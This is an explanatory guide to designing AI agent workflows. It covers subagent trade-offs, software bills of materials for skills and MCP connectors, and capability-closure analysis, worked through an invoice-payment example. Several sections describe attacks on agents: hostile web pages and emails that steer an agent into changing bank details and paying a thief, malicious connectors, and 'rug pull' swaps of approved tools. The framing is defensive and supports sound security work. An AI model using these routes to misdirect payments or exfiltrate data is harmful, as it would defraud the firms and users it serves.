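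Using multiple agents helped more on hard tasks, but a single agent could often achieve nearly the same gains with fewer resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told a single agent to try out the reference program before starting produced most of the gain. Agents that periodically started a new session with an empty conversation also made faster early progress than agents that continued the same conversation.

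*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) makes a stronger case for teams. In Geng's system, CAID, a manager agent works out how the parts of a program depend on each other and gives each engineer agent its own copy of the code. The engineers test their work, and the manager merges it. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points at writing software libraries from scratch and by 26.7 at reproducing research papers. Giving the single agent more steps didn't help, because it went in circles or broke code that had worked.

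Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. Geng used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 2.5, which are older than the models Zhang used. Zhang found that the advantage of subagents shrank from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol as single agents checked their own work more. A builder whose agent stalls should probably tell it to check its work, or restart it with a clean context, before adding more agents.

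### The advice to remove subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises businesses to merge many of their subagents back into the main agent. In comparisons at several firms, a single agent that loaded skills as needed frequently did better than a group of subagents, and it often cost less and responded faster. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind the agent its customers talked to, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

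Companies often end up with such designs because each department builds its own subagent, until the workflow copies the organisation chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the advice, lists the consequences: details get lost at every handover, departments write conflicting rules into the same prompt, and each measures its own part while nobody measures the whole. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its previous setup. The customers are anonymous, though, so outsiders can't check these comparisons.

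Anthropic recommends keeping subagents in three situations: when a single agent measurably gets worse because its context is too full, when several tasks need to run in parallel with fresh contexts, and when a single agent struggles to pick the right tool or has conflicting instructions.

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig makes a similar case based on experience with OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. Neubig's example is a system with separate agents for planning, reproducing a fault, locating it, editing the code and verifying the repair. The verifier can't look for the faulty file itself because only the locator has the tools for that. If the locator passes on only a summary, the editor may lack a detail it needs. Someone also has to maintain all the separate prompts. Neubig would instead give one agent general tools and combine the prompts, but acknowledges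 that long prompts cost more and can distract the model.

Neubig also co-wrote the paper on CAID, so the objection is to structure that doesn't fit the problem, not to all teams of agents. The engineer who wrote *Building an internal agent* often thought subagents were necessary, but each time found an alternative that felt more natural. The engineer built them anyway and eventually found a use for them in workflows controlled by ordinary code.

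Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has partly changed its mind about using multiple agents. In 2025, its *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argued that subagents which can't see each other's work make conflicting assumptions. Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now work well, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others contribute advice or criticism. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe, and does best when it hasn't seen Devin's earlier context. Yan still considers swarms of agents that negotiate freely with each other "mostly a distraction".

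### What large teams have achieved

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). The problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. No single person or program had solved it before, but one of OpenAI's agents might have solved it alone, given more time.

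A month later OpenAI released 372 further results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which rules out teams of thousands. Large teams may still be necessary for the hardest problems.

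Mathematics also suits large teams because proofs can be checked. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and it doesn't matter how many fail as long as someone can recognise the one that succeeds. Yan makes the same point about well-known demonstrations in which many agents wrote a web browser or a compiler. If ten agents gave the office manager ten opinions on whether a supplier was genuine, the manager would have no comparable way to tell which was right.

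Some programmers use teams to avoid waiting. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) enthusiastically describes a tool that runs from two to over a hundred Claude agents on one machine. Its author had been spending too much time watching a single agent work. The author consults for the investment fund that built the tool, and the fund has a large stake in Anthropic. Benchmark scores don't measure waiting time, so they may undervalue teams for people who sit in front of the screen, but an invoice workflow that runs unattended gains nothing from shorter waits.

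### The comparison with microservices

*Why AI Agents Are Repeating 2019's Microservices Mistake* (Nalagath, 2026) compares agents to microservices, the small, separate programs into which many firms split their large applications. Splitting them let each team change and release its own part without waiting for the others. But calls that had stayed inside one program now had to cross a network, where they took longer and could fail, and finding a fault could mean searching through a dozen programs.

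Much of this carries over to agents. The extra turns in Kim and colleagues' study are the same kind of overhead, and the workflows that copy an organisation chart are an example of Conway's law, a programmers' maxim from the 1960s that organisations produce systems that mirror their own lines of communication. In both cases, designers can easily add a part without seeing how much overhead it creates for the whole system.

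The comparison with microservices fails at the boundaries between the parts. Splitting an application into services gives a programmer more precise contracts between them, because a microservice normally accepts and returns data in a declared format. A caller that requests a supplier's address gets an address or an error. Splitting an agent usually creates vague contracts, because agents usually exchange prose. A subagent's summary can leave out something the orchestrator needed but lacked the information to request, and nothing in the reply will show that it is missing.

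Builders can partly fix this problem. The agents in CAID exchange structured instructions and tested code instead of chatting, which is close to how well-run microservices work. Performance dropped significantly when Geng let all the agents edit the same copy of the code.

The reasons for splitting services and agents also differ. A firm might separate two services so it can run fifty copies of the busy one and two of the quiet one, or write them in different programming languages. A "tax specialist" and a "shipping specialist" are often the same model with different instructions, and one agent could load both sets as skills. This also makes a mistaken split easier to undo. Merging two services can take months of rewriting, but a builder can often remove a subagent by turning its instructions into a skill and adding its tools to the main agent's list.

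### Whether the research subagent earns its place

Most of the invoice work has to happen in order, since nobody can match an amount before reading it, and nobody should pay it before matching it. In that respect, it is more like making a wall in Minecraft than analysing a company's finances. WorkBench is probably the closest of the six benchmarks, and teams did between 11% worse and 6% better than a single agent on it.

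The research subagent doesn't meet Anthropic's three conditions either. Looking up one unknown supplier won't fill the context window, and the records agent can't decide about the invoice until it has the answer. If the records agent did the research itself, two web tools would replace the subagent in its tool list, which would grow from seven tools to eight. If performance were the only concern, the manager should remove the subagent.

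The better argument for keeping the research subagent is about permissions, which Anthropic lists as a good use of subagents. Neubig also makes an exception for cases where one agent has access to privileged information. Anyone can write a web page, including someone who wants to mislead an agent, so it is safer to have the pages read by the research subagent, which can't change bank details or make payments as the records agent can. This protection is incomplete, because the subagent's report still goes to the records agent and may repeat whatever was on the page. It would help to replace the free-text report with a short form for the registered name, company number, address and whether an independent source confirms them.

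The manager can test the choice by running the same invoices from unknown suppliers through both versions and comparing the decisions, the cost and the time. The amount of information each version finds is a bad measure. *The Agent Team That Found More and Failed* (Bartak, 2026) describes a small trial at the software company Orbyt Labs in which a team of research agents produced more accepted findings than one agent but resolved fewer of the research requests, and the company didn't keep the team.

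The same question applies to the records agent, because a script could handle the routine invoices. If four out of five are routine, the manager would have to deal with the remaining fifth by hand, which may be worth it to know that no payment can skip a check. Suppose the manager decides this is too much work and keeps both agents. The records agent handles the awkward invoices, and the research subagent keeps strangers' web pages away from the payment tool.

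## Listing every part and keeping the list current

The research subagent protects the payment tool only if it has no way of its own to pay anyone or change bank details. The office manager believes it has none, but can't be sure without going through every part of the workflow, including parts that nobody at the firm picked. A connector comes with the software packages it uses. A skill may tell the agent to use another skill, and either may send data to an outside service.

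Software companies track the parts of their systems in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of each part with its version, source and dependencies. If someone finds a flaw in a package, a company with a good list can quickly look up which of its programs contain it. A list for an agent workflow has to cover more kinds of parts, and many of them can change even when no one at the company edits them.

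### What to record about each part

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners set out the basics for ordinary software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 (2026) published a supplement for AI systems, which Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes as voluntary. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* gives the supplement's seven headings: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

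None of these headings is specific to tools or skills. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose extra fields for an agent's tools, permissions and memory, and for which actions need a person's approval. By their count, this format covers 14 of 16 things a reviewer would want to know about an agent, while an ordinary software list covers one. They chose the 16 themselves, so the size of the gap means little. Still, an ordinary list won't show the manager whether an agent can send an email without approval.

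For a small workflow, a spreadsheet with the following information is enough to start with.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version name, which agents use it |
| Instructions the builder wrote | A hash of the text, who may change it |
| Skill | Repository and path it came from, version, a hash of its folder, everything it tells the agent to use |
| Package | Name, version, source, the packages it needs |
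| Connector | Source and version, the command or address that starts it, every tool's name, description and arguments, which agents can call each tool, which accounts it can use |
| Outside service | Who runs it, its address, what data it gets, which part contacts it |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text or file. Changing a single comma changes the code, so comparing two hashes shows whether two copies are identical, but not what differs or whether the difference matters.

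The row for connectors is long because the manager can't learn much from the package name alone. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a connector's tool names, descriptions and arguments directly affect what an agent plans and does. *AgentFlow* (2026) adds that the list should record which agents can call which tools. In the invoice workflow, the manager would use this information to confirm that only the records agent can call the payment tool.

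Models are harder to identify. Anyone can compute a hash of an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that users of closed models such as Claude and Gemini can't, because the weights stay with the provider. The manager can at least record a dated version name, if the provider offers one, instead of a general name that may later refer to a different model.

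### Following each dependency down to its own

To find the remaining parts, the manager looks up what each known part needs, adds anything new to the list, and repeats this for the additions until nothing new turns up. This search finds transitive dependencies, which are parts the workflow needs only because another of its parts needs them. The manager can't trace dependencies past an outside service without being able to see what that service uses.

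Programs can do this search for packages, which usually come with a file listing the other packages they need. But skills have no standard way to list what they need. A skill might mention a package in the middle of a paragraph, name another skill as the next step, or include a script that contacts a website.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, built a program that looks for a skill's dependencies in its description, instructions and scripts. It treats an installation command as firm evidence. If the text merely mentions a package, the program checks that a package with exactly that name exists and that the context suggests the skill needs it. It compares repositories and paths as well as names to recognise other skills. It sets doubtful cases aside, then analyses each skill it has found in the same way.

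Two researchers had marked 1,586 dependencies by hand in 500 skills. The program found 98% of them (its recall, R), and 92% of the dependencies it reported were right (its precision, P). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.92 × 0.98) / (0.92 + 0.98) ≈ 0.95

It also scored 0.95 on 100 skills with several layers of dependencies. Existing tools for listing packages scored at most 0.25, mainly because they can't detect skills or services. Even on packages alone, the best of them scored only 0.58. The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro, given a fixed prompt, scored 0.52 and found 55% of the dependencies. An office manager who asks a chatbot what a skill depends on may learn of only about half the dependencies, although a newer model or a better prompt could well find more.

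In June 2026, Jia and colleagues ran the program on 1,434,046 public skills. These are the fields the skills declared:

| Field | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.52% |
| Name | 99.49% |
| Version | 20.12% |
| Licence | 11.25% |
| Anything resembling a list of dependencies | 1.40% |

By contrast, 36.60% of the skills had at least one direct dependency. The program found outside services in 22.25%, packages in 15.48% and other skills in 8.92%. The declared fields are good enough for an agent to decide when to load a skill, but a person can seldom tell from them what the skill depends on.

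Even a name doesn't reliably identify a skill. Of the skills, 58.73% shared their name with at least one other, and 99.31% of those with shared names had different contents. An entry with only the name "invoice-reconciler" could refer to any of several skills, so the list also needs the repository, the path and a hash.

The skill "windows-95-web-designer" shows how far dependencies can spread. It lists three other skills and no packages as direct dependencies, but those three lead to further skills, and the complete list comes to 1,938 parts, of which 1,754 are packages. This case is extreme, since most skills with dependencies bring in few extra parts. The median ratio of transitive (indirect) to direct dependencies was only 0.5, though it was above 130 for one skill in a hundred.

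Skills mostly inherited their package dependencies from other skills. This happened in 71.87% of cases where a skill depended on a package from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, and 73.33% of cases for PyPI, the main source for Python. For example, 1,495 skills depended directly on the npm package rimraf, and another 5,160 inherited it even though its name doesn't appear in their own text.

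These numbers describe what a skill can bring in, which is more than a run will use. The program counts optional dependencies, and an agent may never load a second skill that the first one mentions. Designing a web page doesn't start all 1,754 packages. But the office manager can't tell in advance which optional parts an unusual invoice will need, so they all belong on the list.

### Cycles

Some skills depend on each other in a circle. In one collection, a skill for Microsoft's Defender security software leaves the design of detection rules to a second skill. That second skill refers to others about threat hunting and another Microsoft product, which refer back to it. Jia and colleagues found that 30.41% of the skills with dependencies had at least one dependency that was part of a cycle. The largest example they describe is 140 skills about storing Bitcoin, all connected by references to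 one another.

Careful reviewers usually work from the bottom up. They approve parts that need nothing else, then parts that need only approved ones, and so on. This doesn't work when parts depend on each other in a cycle. If the currency skill and the rounding skill need each other, neither can be approved first. Approving one provisionally doesn't help much, because a later edit to the other can change what the approved skill does.

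The solution is to treat all the parts in a cycle as one. Suppose A needs B, B needs C, C needs B, and C also needs D. B and C depend on each other, so they form a group called a strongly connected component. With that group counted as a single part, the order is D, then B and C together, then A. This always works, but it can leave a lot to read at once. Anyone who wants to use one of the 140 Bitcoin skills has to review the whole set, and any edit to one of them is a reason to review the others again.

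Reviewing only the skill at the top can miss serious problems. Jia and colleagues looked for connectors with publicly reported security problems and found 29 skills that led to one, 27 of them only through another part. One such connector was postmark-mcp, which the security company Snyk had exposed as malicious for harvesting users' emails. A skill in a public repository still referred to postmark-mcp, so other skills that relied on that skill were also connected to it, without naming it.

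### Why a listing is weak evidence

The manager has to record what each connector's tools do. The easiest source is the description in the listing, which is also what the agent reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for 18 types of defect in the descriptions from 10,831 MCP servers. They flagged wrong explanations of a tool's arguments in 3,449 servers, missing descriptions of what a tool returns in 3,093, behaviour that the description left out in 931, and described behaviour that didn't exist in 572. The most common defect, in 73% of servers, was a tool name that other tools also used, which causes confusion but doesn't make the description false. GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, did much of the sorting, so the counts are rough.

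Wang and colleagues also had the same model choose among servers that did the same job. It picked the one with the best-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. An agent can therefore favor a connector because its description is well written, even if its code is no better.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code more systematically in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and used separate prompts to ask a language model whether each tool's description and code agreed and whether they disagreed. A third prompt settled conflicting answers. The description and code disagreed for 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

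Many of the mismatches are fairly harmless. In 35.4% of them, the tool did less than its description promised. About a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools, involved undeclared side effects such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The real number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. When the researchers checked 200 tools that had passed, they found five that were inconsistent, and at that rate the method missed about 380 mismatches.

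Two of their examples would matter to the office manager. According to its description, a tool for trading on an exchange asks for the user's approval before it submits an order, but the code submits the order at once. Another tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", which means turning a document on the user's computer into text. Its code uploads the whole file to an outside company. The word "local" might refer only to where the file starts, so the description isn't exactly a lie, but few users would guess from it that their invoices are uploaded.

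### Registry data against live servers

Listings can also be wrong about whether a connector still exists and who controls it. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) checked 52,539 entries in mid-2025, across four registries that link to code stored elsewhere. Only 1,379 of the links were dead, but in 212 of those cases the owner's GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. A stranger could have taken the name and put new code at the old address, and the registry would still have linked to it.

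In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) checked servers directly, finding 640 live MCP servers on the public internet over four rounds in July 2026 and testing 414 of them. Of the 464 that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, and many were probably experiments that nobody relied on. The study leaves out connectors that run on the user's own computer. A well-maintained mail connector should last longer, but a registry snapshot is a poor guide to which servers are still running.

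Padilla gives other reasons not to rely on registry data. A live server may run a different version from the one listed, and its operator may have changed the settings. Logins also make servers harder for outsiders to check. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 listed addresses and reached 76, of which 63 required a login before showing their tools. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, the measurements are from June 2025, and several entries in the paper's reference list look like placeholders. Logins matter less to a customer, who has an account and can request the tool list directly from the server.

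Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, published data that store the tools in a directory's listings separately from those that live servers reported. The data would allow a large comparison of the two, but the researchers haven't made one. They tried to identify the servers named in 9,200 entries from projects' settings files and succeeded for only 5,975. The projects' builders may know which servers the remaining entries refer to, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

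The manager should therefore start each connector, request its list of tools, and record that list instead of the marketplace's summary. The record will then match what the agent receives, but someone still has to read the code, or monitor which addresses the connector contacts, to learn what the tools actually do.

### The invoice workflow's list

Suppose the manager asks a programmer friend to help for a day, and together they come up with this list.

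| Part | How it got there | What fixes its version | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for both agents | Chosen | Dated version name | Model provider |
| Instructions for the two agents | Written by the manager | Hash of the text | Office computer |
| Mail connector | Chosen | Version number | Office computer |
| 41 packages | Came with the mail connector | Lockfile | Office computer |
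| PDF conversion service | Came with the mail connector | Nothing | Unknown company |
| Two records tools and the payment tool | Chosen | Nothing | Accounting provider |
| Two web tools for the research subagent | Chosen | Nothing | Search provider |
| Reconciliation skill | Chosen | Hash of the folder | Office computer |
| Currency skill and rounding skill | Came with the reconciliation skill | Hash of each folder | Office computer |
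| Exchange-rate website | Came with the currency skill | Nothing | Website owner |

The manager chose or wrote 10 of these parts, and the other 45 came with them. Most of those 45 are ordinary packages that the manager can ignore unless somebody reports a flaw in one. The list will then show that the firm has that package.

The mail connector's third tool is accurately described as returning "the text of an attachment", but it gets that text by uploading the attachment to a PDF conversion service. An unknown company has therefore received every invoice that arrived as a PDF, including bank details and prices. The manager had looked at the tool list many times and had no reason to suspect this.

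The currency skill and the rounding skill refer to each other, so the manager has to read them together. The currency skill also includes an instruction to get the day's rate from a particular website. The records agent can't open websites, but it can delegate that to the research subagent. The list shows that both agents are there, but not what they can do together.

### When a part changes

The manager's list may be out of date within days if a connector's maintainer, a skill's author or the model provider changes something, and even an improvement can change which invoices get paid.

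Pinning a part means telling the software to use one exact version. Otherwise, updates can arrive unnoticed. Li and Gao point out that a common command for starting MCP servers, when run with the tag "latest", fetches the newest version from npm each time. Replacing that tag with a version number pins the connector, but its 41 packages can still change because a package often accepts a range of versions of the packages it needs. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones.

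Jia and colleagues recommend a similar record for skills, listing each one's exact version, source repository and path. People often share skills by copying them, which breaks the link to the original, so a copy stays the same until someone edits it but also misses every correction to the original. The researchers found copies of a known malicious skill in another repository long after security companies had reported the original.

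Pinning a package always preserves its flaws, but leaving it unpinned is also risky. Attackers once compromised axios, a popular npm package, and Jia and colleagues found skills whose instructions install axios without specifying a version, so users get whichever version is current. The manager is better off pinning everything and updating perhaps once a month, and immediately when someone reports a serious flaw.

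Changes to tools after approval need separate attention. In a "rug pull," a connector offers harmless tools, gets the user's approval, and then alters the tools. The best-known example is CVE-2025-54136, also called MCPoison. According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, researchers at the security company Check Point showed that the code editor Cursor kept trusting an approved connector after someone had swapped the command that starts it. Cursor had tied the approval to the connector's name and didn't check whether the command had changed.

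This was a demonstration by researchers. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* says that, as of April 2026, there was no known confirmed attack on a working MCP system with named victims, and that the MCP specification had no built-in way to track changes to tool definitions or require new approval for them. PolicyLayer is a vendor with an interest in the problem, but an ordinary update can cause the same trouble without any attacker. For example, the payment tool's description might change from "pays the recorded amount" to "pays the recorded amount, or the full balance if several invoices are open". The accounting provider may consider this a helpful feature, but the office manager would want to know about it before the next payment.

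The standard doesn't require a check, so the builder's own software has to make one. When the manager approves a tool, the software stores a hash of its name, description and arguments. It computes the hashes again each time it loads the tool list, and if one differs, it blocks that tool until the manager has compared the old text with the new. Padilla's tests similarly request the tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and report any change in names or arguments that the server didn't announce. A check for everyday use should also cover the description, because the agent follows it.

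These checks cover only what goes into the hash. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the documentation for a checking tool, says the tool would miss the MCPoison attack because it compares descriptions and not the command that starts the connector. The manager should store that command as well. Even then, a hash doesn't cover what a tool returns when the agent calls it. In Li and Gao's experiments, misleading error messages from a tool steered models into unwanted actions more often than misleading descriptions did.

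Frequent warnings can also wear people down. Maintainers often reword descriptions, and a manager who has approved twenty harmless changes may not read the next one. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests checking the version number. If it changed along with the description, the change was probably a normal update and can wait for a routine review. A description that changed without a new version number should raise an alarm. This is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but the routine review is still necessary because an attacker can raise the version number too.

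The manager can't tell how the workflow will behave just by reading the new text, so they need a regression run, which repeats a fixed set of old inputs after a change and compares the results with the earlier ones. The 20 invoices from the prediction test would make a good start, again with a stand-in for the payment tool. The comparison should look at what happened to each invoice, since a tool's report may be wrong. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes cases where a tool logged an operation as successful although it had no effect.

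As in the prediction test, 20 ordinary invoices can easily miss something rare. If an update changes the outcome for 5% of invoices, a random set needs about 60 to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected invoice. The unusual cases the manager made up for the prediction test belong in the set too, because an update is more likely to change their outcomes than that of a plain invoice from a regular supplier.

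It also helps to keep the old lists and compare them. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their descriptions of 13 agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified all 33 correctly. Because they edited the lists directly, the program only had to compare accurate lists, which is easy. It wouldn't detect a new tool that nobody had written down, so the manager should generate as much of the list as possible from the running workflow.

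### Parts on someone else's server

A pinned version, a lockfile or a hash can keep a part the same as long as the part runs on the firm's own computer. Five of the parts on the manager's list run elsewhere. The company that runs a remote tool can replace its code at any time without changing the tool's name, description or arguments, so every hash will still match.

Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, warns that an operator can rewrite a remote tool's description at any time and that the new text reaches the agent without another request for approval. Stored hashes would reveal the change. Sohail proposes adding a public log in which operators register each version of their tools' definitions, so that anyone can check whether a server is showing the registered one. Neither measure would detect a change to the tool's code.

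With closed models, the builder has to trust the provider's promise that a dated version name will always refer to the same model. The survey that points out the problem with hashes suggests that providers issue a certificate linking each name to a particular version. That would make the promise more formal, but the builder still couldn't inspect the weights. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the manager should plan a regression run for the move to a new model.

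Regular regression runs can reveal even unannounced changes in a remote part's behavior, but only after they happen and only for inputs like those in the test set. They can't reveal what a service does with the data it gets. For example, the PDF conversion service could return perfect text for years while keeping a copy of every invoice.

In this case the manager can do better by replacing the service with a conversion program that runs on the office computer and whose version can be pinned. The model, the accounting provider's tools, the search tools and the exchange-rate website will stay remote. For each of them, the manager adds to the list what data it receives and the date of the last regression run that gave the expected results.

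## Working out what the parts can do together

The office manager's list shows every part of the workflow, but not what the parts can do together. The most worrying combination is still the one the thief used, in which the records agent changed a vendor's bank details and then paid into the new account. The manager could split that agent in two. A payments agent would read the mail, look up vendors and pay invoices, and a vendor agent would change vendors' entries whenever the payments agent requested it. Neither agent could both change the bank details and make the payment itself, which might be enough to stop the thief, but the manager would be wise to check before rebuilding anything.

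### A million sequences

The split workflow would have ten tools: three for mail, two for records, one for payment, two for the web, and one each for handing work to the vendor agent and the research subagent. A run of exactly six calls could follow any of 10⁶, or 1,000,000, sequences. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours. An eleventh tool would raise the number of sequences to 1,771,561.

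Most of the possibilities appear only when parts are combined. *Runaway Reaction* (2026), a paper on combining skills, counts the ordered arrangements of a skill's abilities, using each ability at most once. By that count, a skill with three abilities has 15 arrangements. If two such skills have no abilities in common, a reviewer who looks at them separately sees 30 arrangements and misses the other 1,926 available to an agent that has both.

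The manager therefore needs a method that doesn't go through the sequences. It helps that the manager only needs to know whether an outsider can end up with the firm's money by any route, in whatever order the steps happen.

### Capability closure

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a way to answer such questions. Each ability is a point, such as "can pay the account on file", and each rule has the form "these abilities together give that one". Starting with the abilities a workflow has, the builder applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set, called the capability closure, contains the starting abilities and everything they make possible in combination.

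In symbols, a rule is a pair (S, T), where S is the set of abilities it needs and T is the set it gives. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set C that meets two conditions:

- C contains everything in A.
- For every rule (S, T), if C contains all of S, it also contains all of T.

To compute it, let C₀ = A, and let Cᵢ₊₁ be Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ. Each round either adds an ability or ends the process, so the number of rounds that add something can't exceed the number of abilities. Abilities never disappear from the set, so the order in which the builder applies the rules makes no difference, and the builder doesn't have to check the million sequences.

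Rereading every rule in every round wastes time. Spera uses a faster version:

1. Give each rule a counter, set to the number of abilities it needs.
2. Put the starting abilities on a to-do list.
3. Take one ability off the list and lower the counter of every rule that needs it by one.
4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the list, except for any already found.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

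Each ability goes through the list at most once. With n abilities and m rules that each need at most k abilities, the running time is O(n + mk), which means it grows at most in proportion to n + mk. For 50 abilities and 100 rules that each need up to three abilities, that is about 350 small steps. A computer does this instantly, and a manager with a few rules can do it on paper.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

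Suppose some results are forbidden. Spera counts a set of abilities as safe if its closure contains none of them. The paper's main theorem is that two sets can each be safe but unsafe when combined.

The proof needs only three points, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The point f is forbidden. An agent that has only u₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is {u₁}, which is safe. An agent that has only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together the agents have u₁ and u₂, so the rule applies and their closure is {u₁, u₂, f}.

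The example depends on the rule having two conditions. If every rule had just one, any forbidden result would follow from a single starting ability. The agent with that ability could reach the result alone, so checking the agents separately would be enough. For the same reason, a diagram whose arrows only mean "this ability gives that one" can't show the danger unless it has an extra point for having both abilities.

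### The two invoice agents

For the split workflow, the manager writes down three starting abilities. The payments agent can read text from outsiders, in the mail, and it can pay the account on file. The vendor agent can edit bank details. Two rules describe what these abilities lead to:

- Reading outsiders' text and editing bank details together let an outsider set a supplier's bank details.
- An outsider's power to set bank details, together with the ability to pay the account on file, lets the outsider receive the firm's money. This result is forbidden.

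| Starting abilities | First round adds | Second round adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payments agent: read mail, pay | Nothing | – |
| Vendor agent: edit bank details | Nothing | – |
| Both agents | An outsider can set bank details | An outsider can receive the firm's money |

The payments agent would pass on the thief's announcement of a new account, the vendor agent would make the change, and the next payment to Harlow Paper would go to the thief. Neither agent could have caused this alone, and a reviewer who checked them separately would approve both. Before the split, the records agent had all three abilities, so a review of that agent could at least have revealed the problem.

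*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a paper on authority in automated systems, looks for the smallest groups whose members can together bring about an action. In the original workflow, the smallest group that could misdirect a payment had one member, and after the split it has two. The second member adds little protection, because the vendor agent knows only what the payments agent tells it. When a firm requires two signatures on a cheque, it is protected because the second person can look into the payment and refuse to sign.

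The manager can also use the closure to decide which ability to remove. Reading mail, editing bank details and paying form a minimal unsafe set, which means that they are unsafe together but removing any one of them makes the other two safe. The research subagent also reads outsiders' text, on web pages, and its reports go to the payments agent, so reading web pages, editing bank details and paying form a second minimal unsafe set. Removing access to mail would leave this second set intact. Removing either editing or paying would break both sets. An invoice workflow that can't pay is of little use, so the manager should stop the agents from editing bank details, or have a program block the combination at run time.

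### Finding every unsafe combination

The builder can easily check whether a given set of abilities is minimal and unsafe by computing the closure of the whole set, then again with each member left out in turn. For three abilities, that takes four runs. Spera states that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean nobody knows a fast general method for it. That can't be right as stated, because computing these closures is a fast method.

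Finding the smallest unsafe set really is hard, though, and Spera's proof shows why. Suppose each ability stands for a person, and the forbidden result requires at least one member of every committee in a town. The smallest unsafe set is then the smallest group with at least one member from each committee. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades without finding a method that is fast in all cases.

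There can be too many minimal unsafe sets to list. If a forbidden result needs one ability from each of 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets of starting abilities.

Builders can mostly avoid these problems. They can check whether the workflow is unsafe under their rules with one closure run. If it is, they can go through the abilities one at a time, discarding each one whose removal leaves the set unsafe. The remaining abilities form a minimal unsafe set, though not necessarily the smallest. Finding it takes about one closure run per ability.

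### How often abilities depend on each other

The theorem would matter little if tools rarely depended on several others at once. Spera found such joint dependencies in 383 (42.6%) of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These are ordinary dependencies, and the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous. In Spera's worked example of booking a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, a combination nobody would want to forbid. The 42.6% shows that rules with several conditions are common in work with many tools, so a model of a workflow should be able to express them. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the tasks. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results from them yet.

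### Old mathematics

Security engineers may find all this familiar. Spera acknowledges that researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions can give someone too much power, and that logicians have worked with rules of this form since the 1970s. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) proves that computing a closure is the same as running a program in the simplest form of Datalog, an established database query language. McCullough proved a related theorem in 1988, showing that two systems can each have a certain security property and lose it when they are connected.

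The mathematics is old, which weakens the claim to novelty but not the result. Its age also helps builders, because programs for Datalog already exist and database researchers long ago worked out how to update an answer without recomputing everything. When the manager adds a connector, for example, the old closure remains valid and only needs extending. Removing a part takes more care, because some abilities in the closure may have depended on it.

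### Who writes the rules

More seriously, the closure contains only what follows from the rules. The manager found the theft because one rule was that an email could influence an edit to the vendor records. Without that rule, the closure would have contained nothing forbidden, and the split would have looked safe.

A rule can also be too broad. The vendor agent never reads the mail, so the rule about bank details holds only because the payments agent can pass requests to it. If the agents exchanged no messages and shared no files, combining their abilities would raise a false alarm. The manager can avoid this by treating the handover as a separate ability and adding it to the rule's conditions.

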